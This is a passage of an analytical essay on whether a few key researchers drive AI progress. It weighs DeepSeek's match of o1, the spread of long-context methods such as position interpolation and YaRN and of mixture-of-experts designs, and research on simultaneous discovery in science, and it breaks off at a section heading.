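Google had more to draw on than a blog post. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, credited Flash Thinking's rapid progress partly to more than a decade of work on planning systems such as AlphaGo, 9to5Google (2025) reported. The Decoder instead connects the model with Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Google rehired him in 2024 through a deal worth up to $2.5 billion with his company. If his return explains Google's quick answer to o1, that answer is evidence that certain people matter a great deal, and it does not support Premise 2, which is about labs without such people.

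### Did DeepSeek find the ideas independently?

Mark Chen, one of the leaders of the o1 project, congratulated DeepSeek on an "o1-level reasoning model" in a post on X on 28 January 2025. He said DeepSeek's paper showed that the company had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on its way to o1.

Chen was one of the few people who could compare the two methods, since he knew OpenAI's secret one. He also had little reason to flatter a competitor. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, was accusing DeepSeek that same week of training on OpenAI's outputs. Chen's statement is therefore good evidence that the methods had something important in common. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek found them independently, because he was going by a published paper, which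 can't show how its authors came by their ideas. He also said only that DeepSeek had found "some" of the core ideas. His statement also let every other lab know that the recipe DeepSeek had just published was close to OpenAI's.

R1-Zero was fairly independent by the previous section's definition. Its reinforcement learning needed only questions and answers to check against, and OpenAI had hidden o1's raw chains of thought. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used for pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say this was unintentional. The most important thing DeepSeek got from OpenAI was probably the knowledge that the approach worked. DeepSeek had been using reinforcement learning for maths since at least February 2024, so it might have developed R1 without o1, but nobody knows how much later.

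The essayist Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in November 2024, in reply to the forum post about R1-Lite-Preview. The poster had thought Chinese labs were at least a year behind and no longer knew what to believe. Branwen answered that the result was about what one should have expected. DeepSeek had matched a preview, and OpenAI was already training a much better version of o1 when it released that preview. Going by press reports on Q*, he dated OpenAI's breakthrough to the summer of 2023, nearly a year and a half before R1-Lite-Preview. He put the real gap at six months to a year, and possibly at more than eighteen months if DeepSeek had chosen a method that would not scale and had to start again. He also thought OpenAI's published examples of o1's reasoning had given rivals many hints about the method.

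R1 showed eight weeks later that DeepSeek's method did scale, so the worst case was wrong. The rest of the objection still holds, because R1's release lag of 130 days doesn't measure how long OpenAI had been ahead internally. DeepSeek was well over a year behind if the gap is counted from the early Q* results in mid-2023. Counting from when OpenAI first had a model as good as the full o1, the gap was probably much shorter, perhaps four to eight months, though OpenAI has never given that date. The second starting point is better for Premise 2, which is about matching a capability, because a system that could solve school-level maths problems was far less capable than o1.

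Premise 2 would still hold for these two labs even if the gap were eight months. DeepSeek didn't have the people who made o1, but it had its own core group. Guo and colleagues name 18 core contributors to R1, and credit two of them, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with jointly showing that rewarding correct final answers is enough to bring out long chains of thought. A third, Junxiao Song, proposed GRPO and introduced the rule-based rewards for maths. OpenAI lists 21 foundational contributors to o1. R1 is strong evidence that those 21 were not the only people who could do this work, but it is also what one would expect if every successful lab needs about twenty such people.

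### Small reproductions after R1

Once DeepSeek had published its paper and the model's weights, much smaller groups could try the method. Open-R1, the Hugging Face project to rebuild the missing code and data, was one of them. Four days after R1's release, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, announced TinyZero. They used R1-Zero's method to train a 3-billion-parameter model on one game, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model began to check its attempts and try alternatives, and the training cost less than $30. At about the same time, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 8,000 problems, raising its AIME score from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent.

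These projects confirmed that reinforcement learning with simple rules improves a model's reasoning, but a model that plays Countdown is far less capable than R1. They also began from models that Alibaba had pretrained at great expense. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that base models already have abilities such as error correction, and that drawing these out for complex tasks takes a lot of compute. Later in 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised the score of one of Alibaba's maths models by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Some of the gains in the small reproductions may therefore have come from abilities the base model already had.

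Outsiders also lacked details that matter at full scale. Lambert called the problems used to train R1, which DeepSeek had not released, "absolutely crucial". An expanded version of the paper later said there were about 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek had left mathematical proofs out of the set because it had no good way to mark them. The expanded paper also gives the clipping limit ε for R1's first round of reinforcement learning as 10, and warns that a lower value can hurt performance while a higher one can make training unstable. A team without that number would have had to find a workable value by trial and error.

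Alibaba came much closer to R1. On 5 March 2025, 44 days after R1's release, it released QwQ-32B, which Alibaba said performed comparably to R1 with only 32 billion parameters (Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*). But Alibaba had its own base models and had released a reasoning model in November 2024, before DeepSeek published anything about R1's training, so it is hard to say how much DeepSeek's paper helped it move so quickly.

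## Long context windows and mixture-of-experts designs

Nearly every frontier lab now uses long context windows and mixture-of-experts designs, but the record of how quickly they spread is more mixed than it is for reasoning models. In June 2023, two groups published almost the same method for lengthening a model's context. But OpenAI and Anthropic took more than a year to sell a context window as long as Google's, and most labs didn't use mixture of experts in their main models until years after Google had published the method.

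### Why long inputs are expensive

A context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, including the user's text, any attached documents and the answer so far. *How LLMs Scaled from 512 to 2M Context* (Arora, 2025) lists context windows of 512 tokens for the original transformer of 2017 and two million for xAI's Grok 4 Fast of September 2025.

In every layer of a transformer, attention gives each pair of tokens a score for how much one should draw on the other. An input of n tokens has about n² pairs, so doubling its length quadruples the computation needed for attention. The blogger shekkari1999 calculates that going from 4,000 tokens to a million multiplies the length by 250 and the attention computation by 62,500. Synthesis AI cites a 2022 proof by Keles and colleagues that no algorithm can compute attention exactly in less than quadratic time unless a widely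 held conjecture about hard computational problems is false.

Attention's computation grows with the square of the input length, while the rest of the model's computation grows in proportion to it, so attention adds little for short inputs. In a typical model with 70 billion parameters, attention requires more computation than everything else once the input exceeds roughly 100,000 tokens. Memory is also a constraint, because the model stores some numbers, called the key-value cache, for every token it has already read. For a model of that size, shekkari1999 puts the cache at 327 kilobytes per token, or 327 gigabytes for a million tokens. One user's million-token conversation would fill more than four of the 80-gigabyte chips common in 2024, not counting the model itself. A lab could therefore know how to build a model that handles a million tokens and still not want to sell it.

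### Position interpolation

Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023 with a window of 2,048 tokens. The limit came from how the models represent position. Attention on its own takes no account of word order, so developers have to add it. LLaMA uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. RoPE splits the numbers that represent a token into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle that depends on the token's position m:

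angle of pair j = m × θⱼ, where θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d)

Here d is the number of values in one attention unit (128 in the smallest LLaMA) and j runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the slowest takes about 8,660 tokens to turn that far. When the model compares two tokens, the rotations partly cancel, so the tokens' positions affect the score only through the distance between them.

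Such a model copes badly with distances even a little longer than those in its training. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, showed that a sum of these rotations can stay small at every distance up to 2,048 and then exceed 8,000 just beyond it. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, perplexity was 7.2 on 2,048-token passages from books and more than 1,000 on 4,096-token passages.

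Their remedy was to squeeze the new positions into the old range. If L is the original window, L′ the new one and f the RoPE function for a token x at position m, position interpolation replaces f with

f′(x, m) = f(x, m × L / L′)

Extending the context window from 2,048 tokens to 8,192 means multiplying each position by 2,048 / 8,192 = 1/4. Token 6,000 gets position 1,500, and the last token, number 8,191, gets position 2,047.75. Two tokens 4,000 apart are now 1,000 apart in position, a distance the model saw often in training. The formula works with fractional positions because a rotation can be by any angle, but the model has to adapt to neighbouring tokens being a quarter of a step apart. Chen and colleagues proved that the error bound for interpolating between known positions is about 600 times smaller than the bound for extrapolating past them.

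After 1,000 steps of further training with rescaled positions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had a perplexity of 6.95 at 8,192 tokens. Without rescaling, the same model had a worse perplexity of 7.69 after 10,000 steps of training on long text, and its effective window had grown only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. Rescaling extended the windows of some LLaMA models to as many as 32,768 tokens.

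### Two discoveries in one month

An independent developer who writes as kaiokendev described the same rescaling in a blog post that June. The developer came up with it while working on SuperHOT, a hobby project based on LLaMA, and used it to extend the context window from 2,000 tokens to 8,000. Chen and colleagues, all at Meta, write that they heard of the post right before releasing their paper. By then, users on Reddit and GitHub were already trying the method with a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute.

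The two discoveries look independent. kaiokendev posted first and so could not have read the paper. The Meta team had a proof and results for four model sizes, some from runs on 128 chips, which would have been a lot to produce in response to a blog post. This is a multiple discovery in Cottier's scheme, and a rare case where we can estimate the counterfactual delay. The method would have arrived on the same day without the Meta team, and within weeks without kaiokendev.

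However, both had the same starting materials. Meta had given researchers LLaMA's weights, which soon leaked to everyone else. Su's formula was public, and thousands of users were running into the 2,048-token limit. The idea changes one line of a formula, and a person with a few chips can test it on a model that somebody else has paid to pretrain. So the episode is good evidence that ideas of this sort don't depend on a few hundred elite researchers, but much weaker evidence about ideas that take ten thousand chips to test.

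Improvements followed almost at once. Within days a Reddit user called bloc97 pointed out that position interpolation slows every rotation equally, including the fast ones that let the model tell close neighbours apart. The proposed fix, "NTK-aware" interpolation, leaves positions alone and raises the base of 10,000 in the RoPE formula instead:

b′ = 10000 × s^(d/(d−2)), where s = L′/L

For a fourfold extension with d = 128, the new base is about 40,900. The fastest pair then rotates at the same speed as before, the slowest rotates at a quarter of its previous speed, and the others are slowed by amounts in between. According to EleutherAI, an open research group, changing the base works better than position interpolation on a model with no further training, but worse after fine-tuning.

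A later version, "NTK-by-parts", adjusts each pair according to how many turns it completes within the original window. Pairs that complete more than 32 keep their speed, those that complete less than one get the full slowdown, and the rest get a partial slowdown. In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) combined this with a correction that sharpens the attention scores, multiplying them by about 1.8 for a 32-fold extension. They extended the context window of Meta's Llama 2 from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 in 600 training steps, using less than 0.1 per cent as much data as its pretraining. Bowen Peng is bloc97, and Jeffrey Quesnelle had also first posted his contribution, a variant that adjusts the scale as the text grows, on Reddit.

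Large companies were using these methods by the end of the summer. Peng and colleagues note that Meta's Code Llama raised RoPE's base to a million, under the name "adjusted base frequency", and that Alibaba's Qwen 7B used Quesnelle's variant. DeepSeek later used YaRN to extend V3's context window to 128,000 tokens. *LongRoPE2* (2025), a paper from Microsoft researchers and others, described a 128,000-token window as standard, with developers rescaling RoPE in a separate stage after pretraining.

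### From 100,000 tokens to a million

Anthropic took the lead in commercial products on 11 May 2023, when it raised Claude's window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, or about 75,000 words (*Introducing 100K Context Windows*, 2023). The start-up MosaicML had just trained a small model that could handle 84,000 tokens, according to a Latent Space account from a year later. OpenAI responded six months after Anthropic's announcement with GPT-4 Turbo, which had a 128,000-token window, and two weeks later Anthropic raised Claude's to 200,000. Willison, in *Introducing Claude 2.1*, wrote that Claude had regained one of its key differentiators, the longer window.

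Google made a larger jump on 15 February 2024, when it announced Gemini 1.5 Pro. A limited group of customers could try it with a context window of a million tokens, up from 32,000 for the previous Gemini. Pichai and Hassabis reported in *Our next-generation model* that it found a planted sentence 99 per cent of the time in blocks of text of up to a million tokens, and that Google had tested ten million in research. The table shows when others reached a million.

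| Date | Model | Window (tokens) | Days after Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, private preview (Google) | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 (Anthropic) | 200,000 on sale, at least 1,000,000 supported | 18 |
| November 2024 | Qwen Turbo (Alibaba) | 1,000,000 | about 260 |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10,000,000 | 415 |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 1,047,576 | 424 |
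| 12 August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, public beta (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 | 544 |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 2,000,000 | about 580 |

Google's two closest rivals thus took fourteen and eighteen months. If release lag were the right measure, these delays would count heavily against Premise 2, and a believer in scarce talent could attribute them to OpenAI and Anthropic lacking Google's long-context team. *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), a Google article, does credit individuals. The plan had been to reach 128,000 tokens until Nikolay Savinov, one of the research leads, suggested a million. Early work by Pranav Shyam set the direction, and the gains from several later breakthroughs turned out to be cumulative.

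The entry for Claude 3 undermines that reading. In the model card, published eighteen days after Google's announcement, Anthropic wrote that the Claude 3 models supported at least a million tokens, though it would initially offer only 200,000. A chart in the card shows the prediction error of the smallest model, Haiku, on texts up to a million tokens long. This is weaker evidence than Google's, because a model can predict the next token well without being able to answer questions about something 800,000 tokens back. Anthropic could in principle have extended Haiku's context window after Google's announcement, since rescaling takes so little training, but more likely it already had the capability. Either way, its research lag was a small fraction of the 544 days.

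*World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention* (2024), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, appeared in the same month as Gemini 1.5. RingAttention cuts a long sequence into blocks, spreads them over many chips, and passes the blocks round in a ring so that no chip has to hold the whole sequence. The Berkeley model was far smaller than Gemini, with 7 billion parameters, and the group ran it partly on chips lent by Google. Three months later, according to Latent Space, outsiders had extended the context window of Meta's new Llama 3 to more than four million tokens within weeks of its release.

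Cost explains Anthropic's delay better than missing knowledge does. *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (Willison, 2025) reports that Anthropic at first offered a million tokens only to customers who had bought at least $400 of credit, and doubled the input price from $3 to $6 per million tokens once a prompt passed 200,000 tokens. Google also charged double above 200,000. By March 2026, Anthropic had dropped the surcharge and charged the same price per token at every length (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic launches 1M-token context window on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, 2026).

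Demand had changed as well. Machel Reid of Google DeepMind told Gartenberg that his first question on seeing a million-token window was "What do you even use this for?" By August 2025, coding agents were an obvious use, since they read whole projects and accumulate long records of their own work. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) lists codebases of more than 75,000 lines and agents making hundreds of tool calls as uses. Zhang estimates that an agent with a 128,000-token window has to compress its notes every half-hour, losing some information each time, while a million tokens might last a four-hour session.

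OpenAI never published a statement like Anthropic's, so nobody outside can say how much of its fourteen months was research.

### Advertised and usable length

The dates in the table are for advertised windows, meaning the longest input the software accepts. Models often perform poorly on much shorter inputs. Epoch AI estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80 per cent, averaged over two tests. In one, models answer questions about the plots of long stories, and in the other they retrieve a particular passage from a long conversation that contains a similar one.

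| Model | Release | Advertised window | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (updated) | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,855 |
| Qwen Turbo | November 2024 | 1,000,000 | 57 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,614 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 |

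By this measure, Llama 4 Scout had not matched Google in any useful sense, even though it had the longest window. OpenAI looks fourteen months late in the first table, but by December 2024 its o1 model had overtaken Google's September model with a window a tenth as long. Training in reasoning probably helped o1 more than any work OpenAI did on context.

The estimates are rough because each comes from a straight line fitted to a handful of scores. The story test stops at 192,000 tokens, so the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an extrapolation. Two listings that appear to be the same March 2025 version of that model have estimates of 122,505 and 13,643. The estimates are reliable enough to show hundredfold differences, but not twofold or threefold ones.

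Models also did worse on long inputs in other tests from the period. AI Central's *The Memory Problem* reports that on one called NoLiMa, 11 of 12 models fell below half their short-text score at 32,000 tokens. Lockwood quotes a study by Chroma, a database company, in which 18 models grew less reliable as the input lengthened. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the models of 2026 very likely do better, since Epoch AI found usable length growing much faster than advertised length, which was itself growing about thirtyfold a year. By 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all offered a million tokens, and so had open models such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which saves computation by letting many of its layers attend to only part of the text. Buyers still can't judge from the advertised length how well a model reasons over all of it.

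### How mixture of experts works

A lab can add long context to a model it already has. It normally has to choose a mixture of experts before pretraining starts.

In each layer of a transformer, an attention step is followed by a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. These feed-forward networks contain most of the model's parameters. In a "dense" model, each token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router chooses separately for every token in every layer, so Google (2024) was simplifying when it told developers that Gemini 1.5 sends a request to a group of expert networks. The experts seldom correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry.

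The router gives each expert i a score sᵢ for the token u, keeps the K experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs Eᵢ(u):

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(u), where gᵢ = sᵢ / (sum of the K highest scores)

Suppose K is 2 and four experts have scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The router picks the third and the first, with weights of 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6 and 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. The other two do not process this token.

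The model therefore has two sizes. If S is the number of parameters that every token uses, M the number of layers with experts, E the number of experts in each, and P the number of parameters in one expert, then

total parameters = S + M × E × P

active parameters = S + M × K × P

DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, has 58 mixture-of-experts layers. Each contains 256 experts of about 44 million parameters, and the router picks eight of them for each token. The experts therefore hold 58 × 256 × 44 million, or about 654 billion, parameters. Each token uses 58 × 8 × 44 million, or about 20 billion, of these. Every token also uses the model's other 17 billion parameters, which are in attention, the vocabulary tables, three dense layers and one additional, always-active expert per mixture-of-experts layer. The model thus has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

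Training compute scales with the number of active parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed eighteen times as much compute. It would probably have been better than V3, since a mixture of experts is usually weaker than a dense model of the same total size, but far less than eighteen times as useful.

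The memory required depends on the total number of parameters. A server has to keep all 671 billion ready because any of them may be needed for the next token. At one byte each, they don't fit on eight 80-gigabyte chips. Developers spread the experts over many chips and send each token to the chips that hold its experts, so a slow network can offset much of the saving.

Routers also tend to play favourites. An expert that does slightly better early in training gets more tokens, improves faster and then gets more still, while others hardly learn. The chips that hold the popular experts fall behind as the rest stand idle. The usual remedy, load balancing, adds a penalty to the training objective:

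penalty = α × E × Σ fᵢpᵢ

fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α is a small constant. With four experts and equal shares, the sum is 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1/4 and the penalty is α. If one expert takes everything, the penalty is 4α. But the penalty also pulls the router away from the best choice for each token. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a different method, adding a small bonus to the scores of underused experts when the router selects and subtracting one from overused experts, while leaving the weights gᵢ alone.

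### From 1991 to the models of 2026

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* in 1991. They trained a few tiny networks, called experts, to divide up a problem such as telling vowels apart, and another network to weigh the experts' answers. All the experts ran on every example, so the design saved no computation.

Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google made the mixture-of-experts design sparse in 2017 by using only the top few experts for each token. They built a language model with up to 137 billion parameters, when one billion was large. GShard, also from Google, brought the method to the transformer in 2020 with a 600-billion-parameter translation model. In January 2021, Switch Transformer simplified routing to one expert per token and reached 1.6 trillion parameters. All this work was public. The Beijing Academy of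 Artificial Intelligence announced a 1.75-trillion-parameter model five months after Switch, and Meta published its own experiments that year.

Yet the best-known large models, including Google's PaLM in 2022, stayed dense. Pichai and Hassabis called the mixture-of-experts architecture of Gemini 1.5 "new" in 2024 and, in the same post, listed the company's papers on the method back to the sparse layer of 2017. Google therefore took seven years to announce a flagship built on a method it had published, even though it still employed many of the people who knew the method best. Shazeer had left in 2021 and returned some months after Gemini 1.5 came out. Google evidently built the model without him, though it had his papers and several of his co-authors.

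The open models moved at about the same time:

| Release | Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active (billions) | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | 47 | 13 | 28% |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 236 | 21 | 9% |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 6% |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 400 | 17 | 4% |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 235 | 22 | 9% |
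| July 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 1,000 | 32 | 3% |

Mixtral used eight large experts and picked two for each token. In January 2024, DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMoE* proposed splitting the experts into smaller pieces, picking more of them, and keeping some always active for knowledge that every token needs. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations. If each expert is split into four, choosing 8 out of 64 takes the same compute and allows 4.4 billion. Most later open models use many small experts, which is why the share of parameters active for each token has fallen so far.

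Moonshot's Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open model as of mid-2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts it at almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4. K3 is almost certainly a mixture of experts, like its predecessor, because a dense model that large would be extremely expensive to run.

### What is known about GPT-4

GPT-4 may have been the first mixture of experts at the frontier, in which case the dates above start too late. OpenAI's technical report of March 2023 describes the model as a transformer but gives no details of its size or hardware and no further details of its architecture. The rest is hearsay, though much of it is consistent. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. A month later SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm,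 reported about 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 experts, two of them active at a time. In March 2024 Nvidia's chief executive presented performance figures for a "GPT-MoE" of 1.8 trillion parameters without saying whose model it was.

Writers now often state as fact that the original GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters. scaling01, for example, refers to "the original 1.8T parameter GPT-4" without giving a source. OpenAI has confirmed only that it uses a mixture-of-experts design in its gpt-oss models, which it released openly in August 2025.

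Mistral released Mixtral nine months after GPT-4, which reportedly also used a mixture of experts, and about five months after the SemiAnalysis article. Competitors may have learned from the rumour that a known idea worked at full scale, as they did from OpenAI's announcement about reasoning models. But neither Mistral nor DeepSeek needed to hear the rumour, since both could read Google's papers.

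### Why a published method waited

Mixture of experts shows that the converse of Premise 1 does not hold, because a lab can be slow without being short of indispensable people. Meta is the clearest example. It had published on the method in 2021, and in its 2024 paper on Llama 3 it said it chose a dense design to make training more stable. Less than a year later, it switched to mixture of experts with Llama 4. An executive told Big Technology that Meta was behind on the method, but Meta already knew about it, so the lag resulted from a decision, or perhaps from a lack of practice.

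The incentives to use a mixture of experts changed between 2021 and 2024. The design is inefficient to serve to a few users, because the chips load many experts to process a handful of tokens. With thousands of simultaneous users every expert stays busy, but hardly any language model had that many before ChatGPT. Faster links between chips and better software for moving tokens between them also helped. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes labs towards risky designs that could save a lot of it, while a lab whose training run is many times larger loses many times more if an unfamiliar design fails. That fits Mistral and DeepSeek, which adopted mixtures of experts before Meta did, but it doesn't explain why Google used them, since Google had more compute than either.

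Skill still mattered. Between the sparse layer of 2017 and DeepSeek-V3, researchers had to learn how to get routers to spread work evenly across experts, how finely to divide the experts, and how to overlap communication between chips with computation. A lab that had never tried could not simply look up the answers, and labs probably spent some of the wait gaining that experience. But many groups in Paris, Hangzhou, Beijing and California gained it, and most published what they learned.

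## Simultaneous discovery and what it says about individuals

The Meta team and the hobbyist who both came up with position interpolation in June 2023 are one of many such cases in the history of science and technology. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and in 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's telephone filing reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray's. Many writers have concluded that a discovery is inevitable once its preconditions exist, regardless of which individuals are there to make it.

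Whether they are right matters for Premise 3. If independent discovery is common, two labs can reach the same result within months without either learning from the other. If it is rare, a quick match suggests that one learned from the other.

### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and don't depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know them in advance.

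The Technium, a blog about technology, quotes some of their examples. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611: Galileo in Italy, Scheiner in Germany, Fabricius in Holland and Harriot in England. The telescope was then about three years old, and anyone who pointed one at the sun could see the spots, so the discovery probably didn't need any of these four.

Their entry on the conservation of energy, which they credit to four people in 1847, is less convincing. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes the historian Thomas Kuhn, who thought this was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". In Kuhn's view, the experiments and concepts from which the theory soon formed had appeared rapidly and in a disorderly way. If each of the four supplied a different part, none of them could have replaced another, and the theory may have needed them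 all.

By 1961, the American sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 cases of discoveries made independently by more than one person or group. He called these multiples, and discoveries made only once singletons. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished when he died. Other people later made the same discoveries. Merton also pointed to how much scientists care about being first, since they would have less reason to hurry if they didn't expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon. Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

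The hypothesis treats even singletons, discoveries made only once, as multiples that somebody cut short, so it is difficult to see what could refute it. Merton himself called it "apparently incorrigible".

### What chance alone would produce

Simultaneous discoveries also occur if discovery is largely a matter of luck. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his own publications, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton credits the historian Derek de Solla Price with a simple model of this. In Price's model, a thousand blindfolded people reach into a tree with a thousand apples, and each grasps one at random. Some apples are grasped by more than one person, while others are left untouched.

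The number of hands on each apple roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the average possible discovery has μ independent discoverers, the probability that exactly k people make it is

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

This distribution arises whenever many people each have a small chance of success. If 100 researchers each have a 1 per cent chance of making a certain discovery within a decade, μ is 1. The probability that all of them miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6 per cent, close to the formula's 36.8 per cent.

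With μ = 1, about 37 per cent of possible discoveries never happen, another 37 per cent have one discoverer, and 26 per cent have two or more. Multiples therefore make up about 42 per cent (26.4 / 63.2) of the discoveries that do happen.

Merton's 264 multiples are the number that the formula gives for 1,000 possible discoveries, which makes the comparison easy:

| Independent discoverers | Expected per 1,000 possible discoveries (μ = 1) | Merton's list |
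|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

Under the model, triplets should be μ/3 times as common as pairs, so Merton's 51 triplets and 179 pairs give a μ of 0.85. If historians have overlooked many pairs, as Simonton suspects, the true value is lower and more discoveries go unmade.

In 1978 Simonton reported that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's list and that of Ogburn and Thomas, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from theirs. He argued that if more than a third of possible discoveries never happen, scientific and technical advance is largely indeterminate. He gave luck so big a part that he rejected both the "great genius" theory and the theory that society makes discoveries inevitable. A year later he tested the theories on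 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance explained the data best, followed by the zeitgeist, meaning the knowledge and interests of the time.

Nobody has observed the missing third, of course. It comes from extending to zero a curve that historians can check only from two upwards.

### The long tail

The model fails in the last row of the table. It predicts fewer than one discovery with six or more discoverers, but Merton's list has eleven. Two of those had nine discoverers, which the model predicts for only about one in a million possible discoveries.

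Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail in larger collections, including Simonton's later catalogue of 1,434 multiples and a set of 880 from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures. This is compatible with Simonton's good fit, because pairs and triplets make up most of any such list, and a curve that fits them can still be badly wrong about sextuplets.

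Li and colleagues conclude that the discoveries on these lists are not independent, but that Merton was right about inevitability. A long tail would also appear if some problems attract far more people than others, which seems to be the case. Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that the most popular group of proteins in one dataset received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

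Uneven attention weakens the argument for inevitability. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have a μ of 0.2 and the other half a μ of 1.8, so that the average is still 1. Then 49 per cent of them never happen, compared with 37 per cent when attention is even, because few people work on the neglected half. Yet multiples rise from 42 to 55 per cent of the discoveries made. A historian who counted only multiples would therefore think discoveries more inevitable when attention is uneven, even though fewer of them happen.

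Li and colleagues also tested Merton's claim on journal articles, using a measure called the disruption index. For a given paper, let Nᵢ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. The index is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

A paper that replaces its predecessors has a D near 1, because later researchers stop citing those predecessors. The team selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and treated papers that shared the same most-cited reference as multiples.

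Two papers can replace the same predecessor without reporting the same discovery, just as gas lamps and electric bulbs both replaced candles but are different inventions. To support their method, Li and colleagues show that a disruptive paper and its most-cited reference share a field 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent by chance, but these fields are as broad as molecular biology.

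The method doesn't establish independence either. In one prominent example, the paper treats the structure of DNA as discovered by James Watson and Francis Crick and, independently, by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. But before Watson and Crick built their model, Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs and Crick had read a report of her measurements.

Worse, the index can exclude real simultaneous discoveries, as Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) showed in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. Peter Higgs and the team of François Englert and Robert Brout independently explained in 1964 how particles can have mass. Higgs cited the other paper, so later papers that cited both counted towards Nⱼ. That single citation lowered his paper's D from 0.28, above the threshold of 0.2, to −0.27, near the bottom of the ranking.

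Kim and colleagues built a different measure that looks for papers that later research uses in similar ways. They checked 80 highly cited papers it had flagged and found that 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries, but another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several publications. So software can find candidates, but someone still has to read the papers to confirm them. The long tail doesn't depend on the disruption index, since it also appears in lists compiled by hand.

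### How often a discovery has a second discoverer

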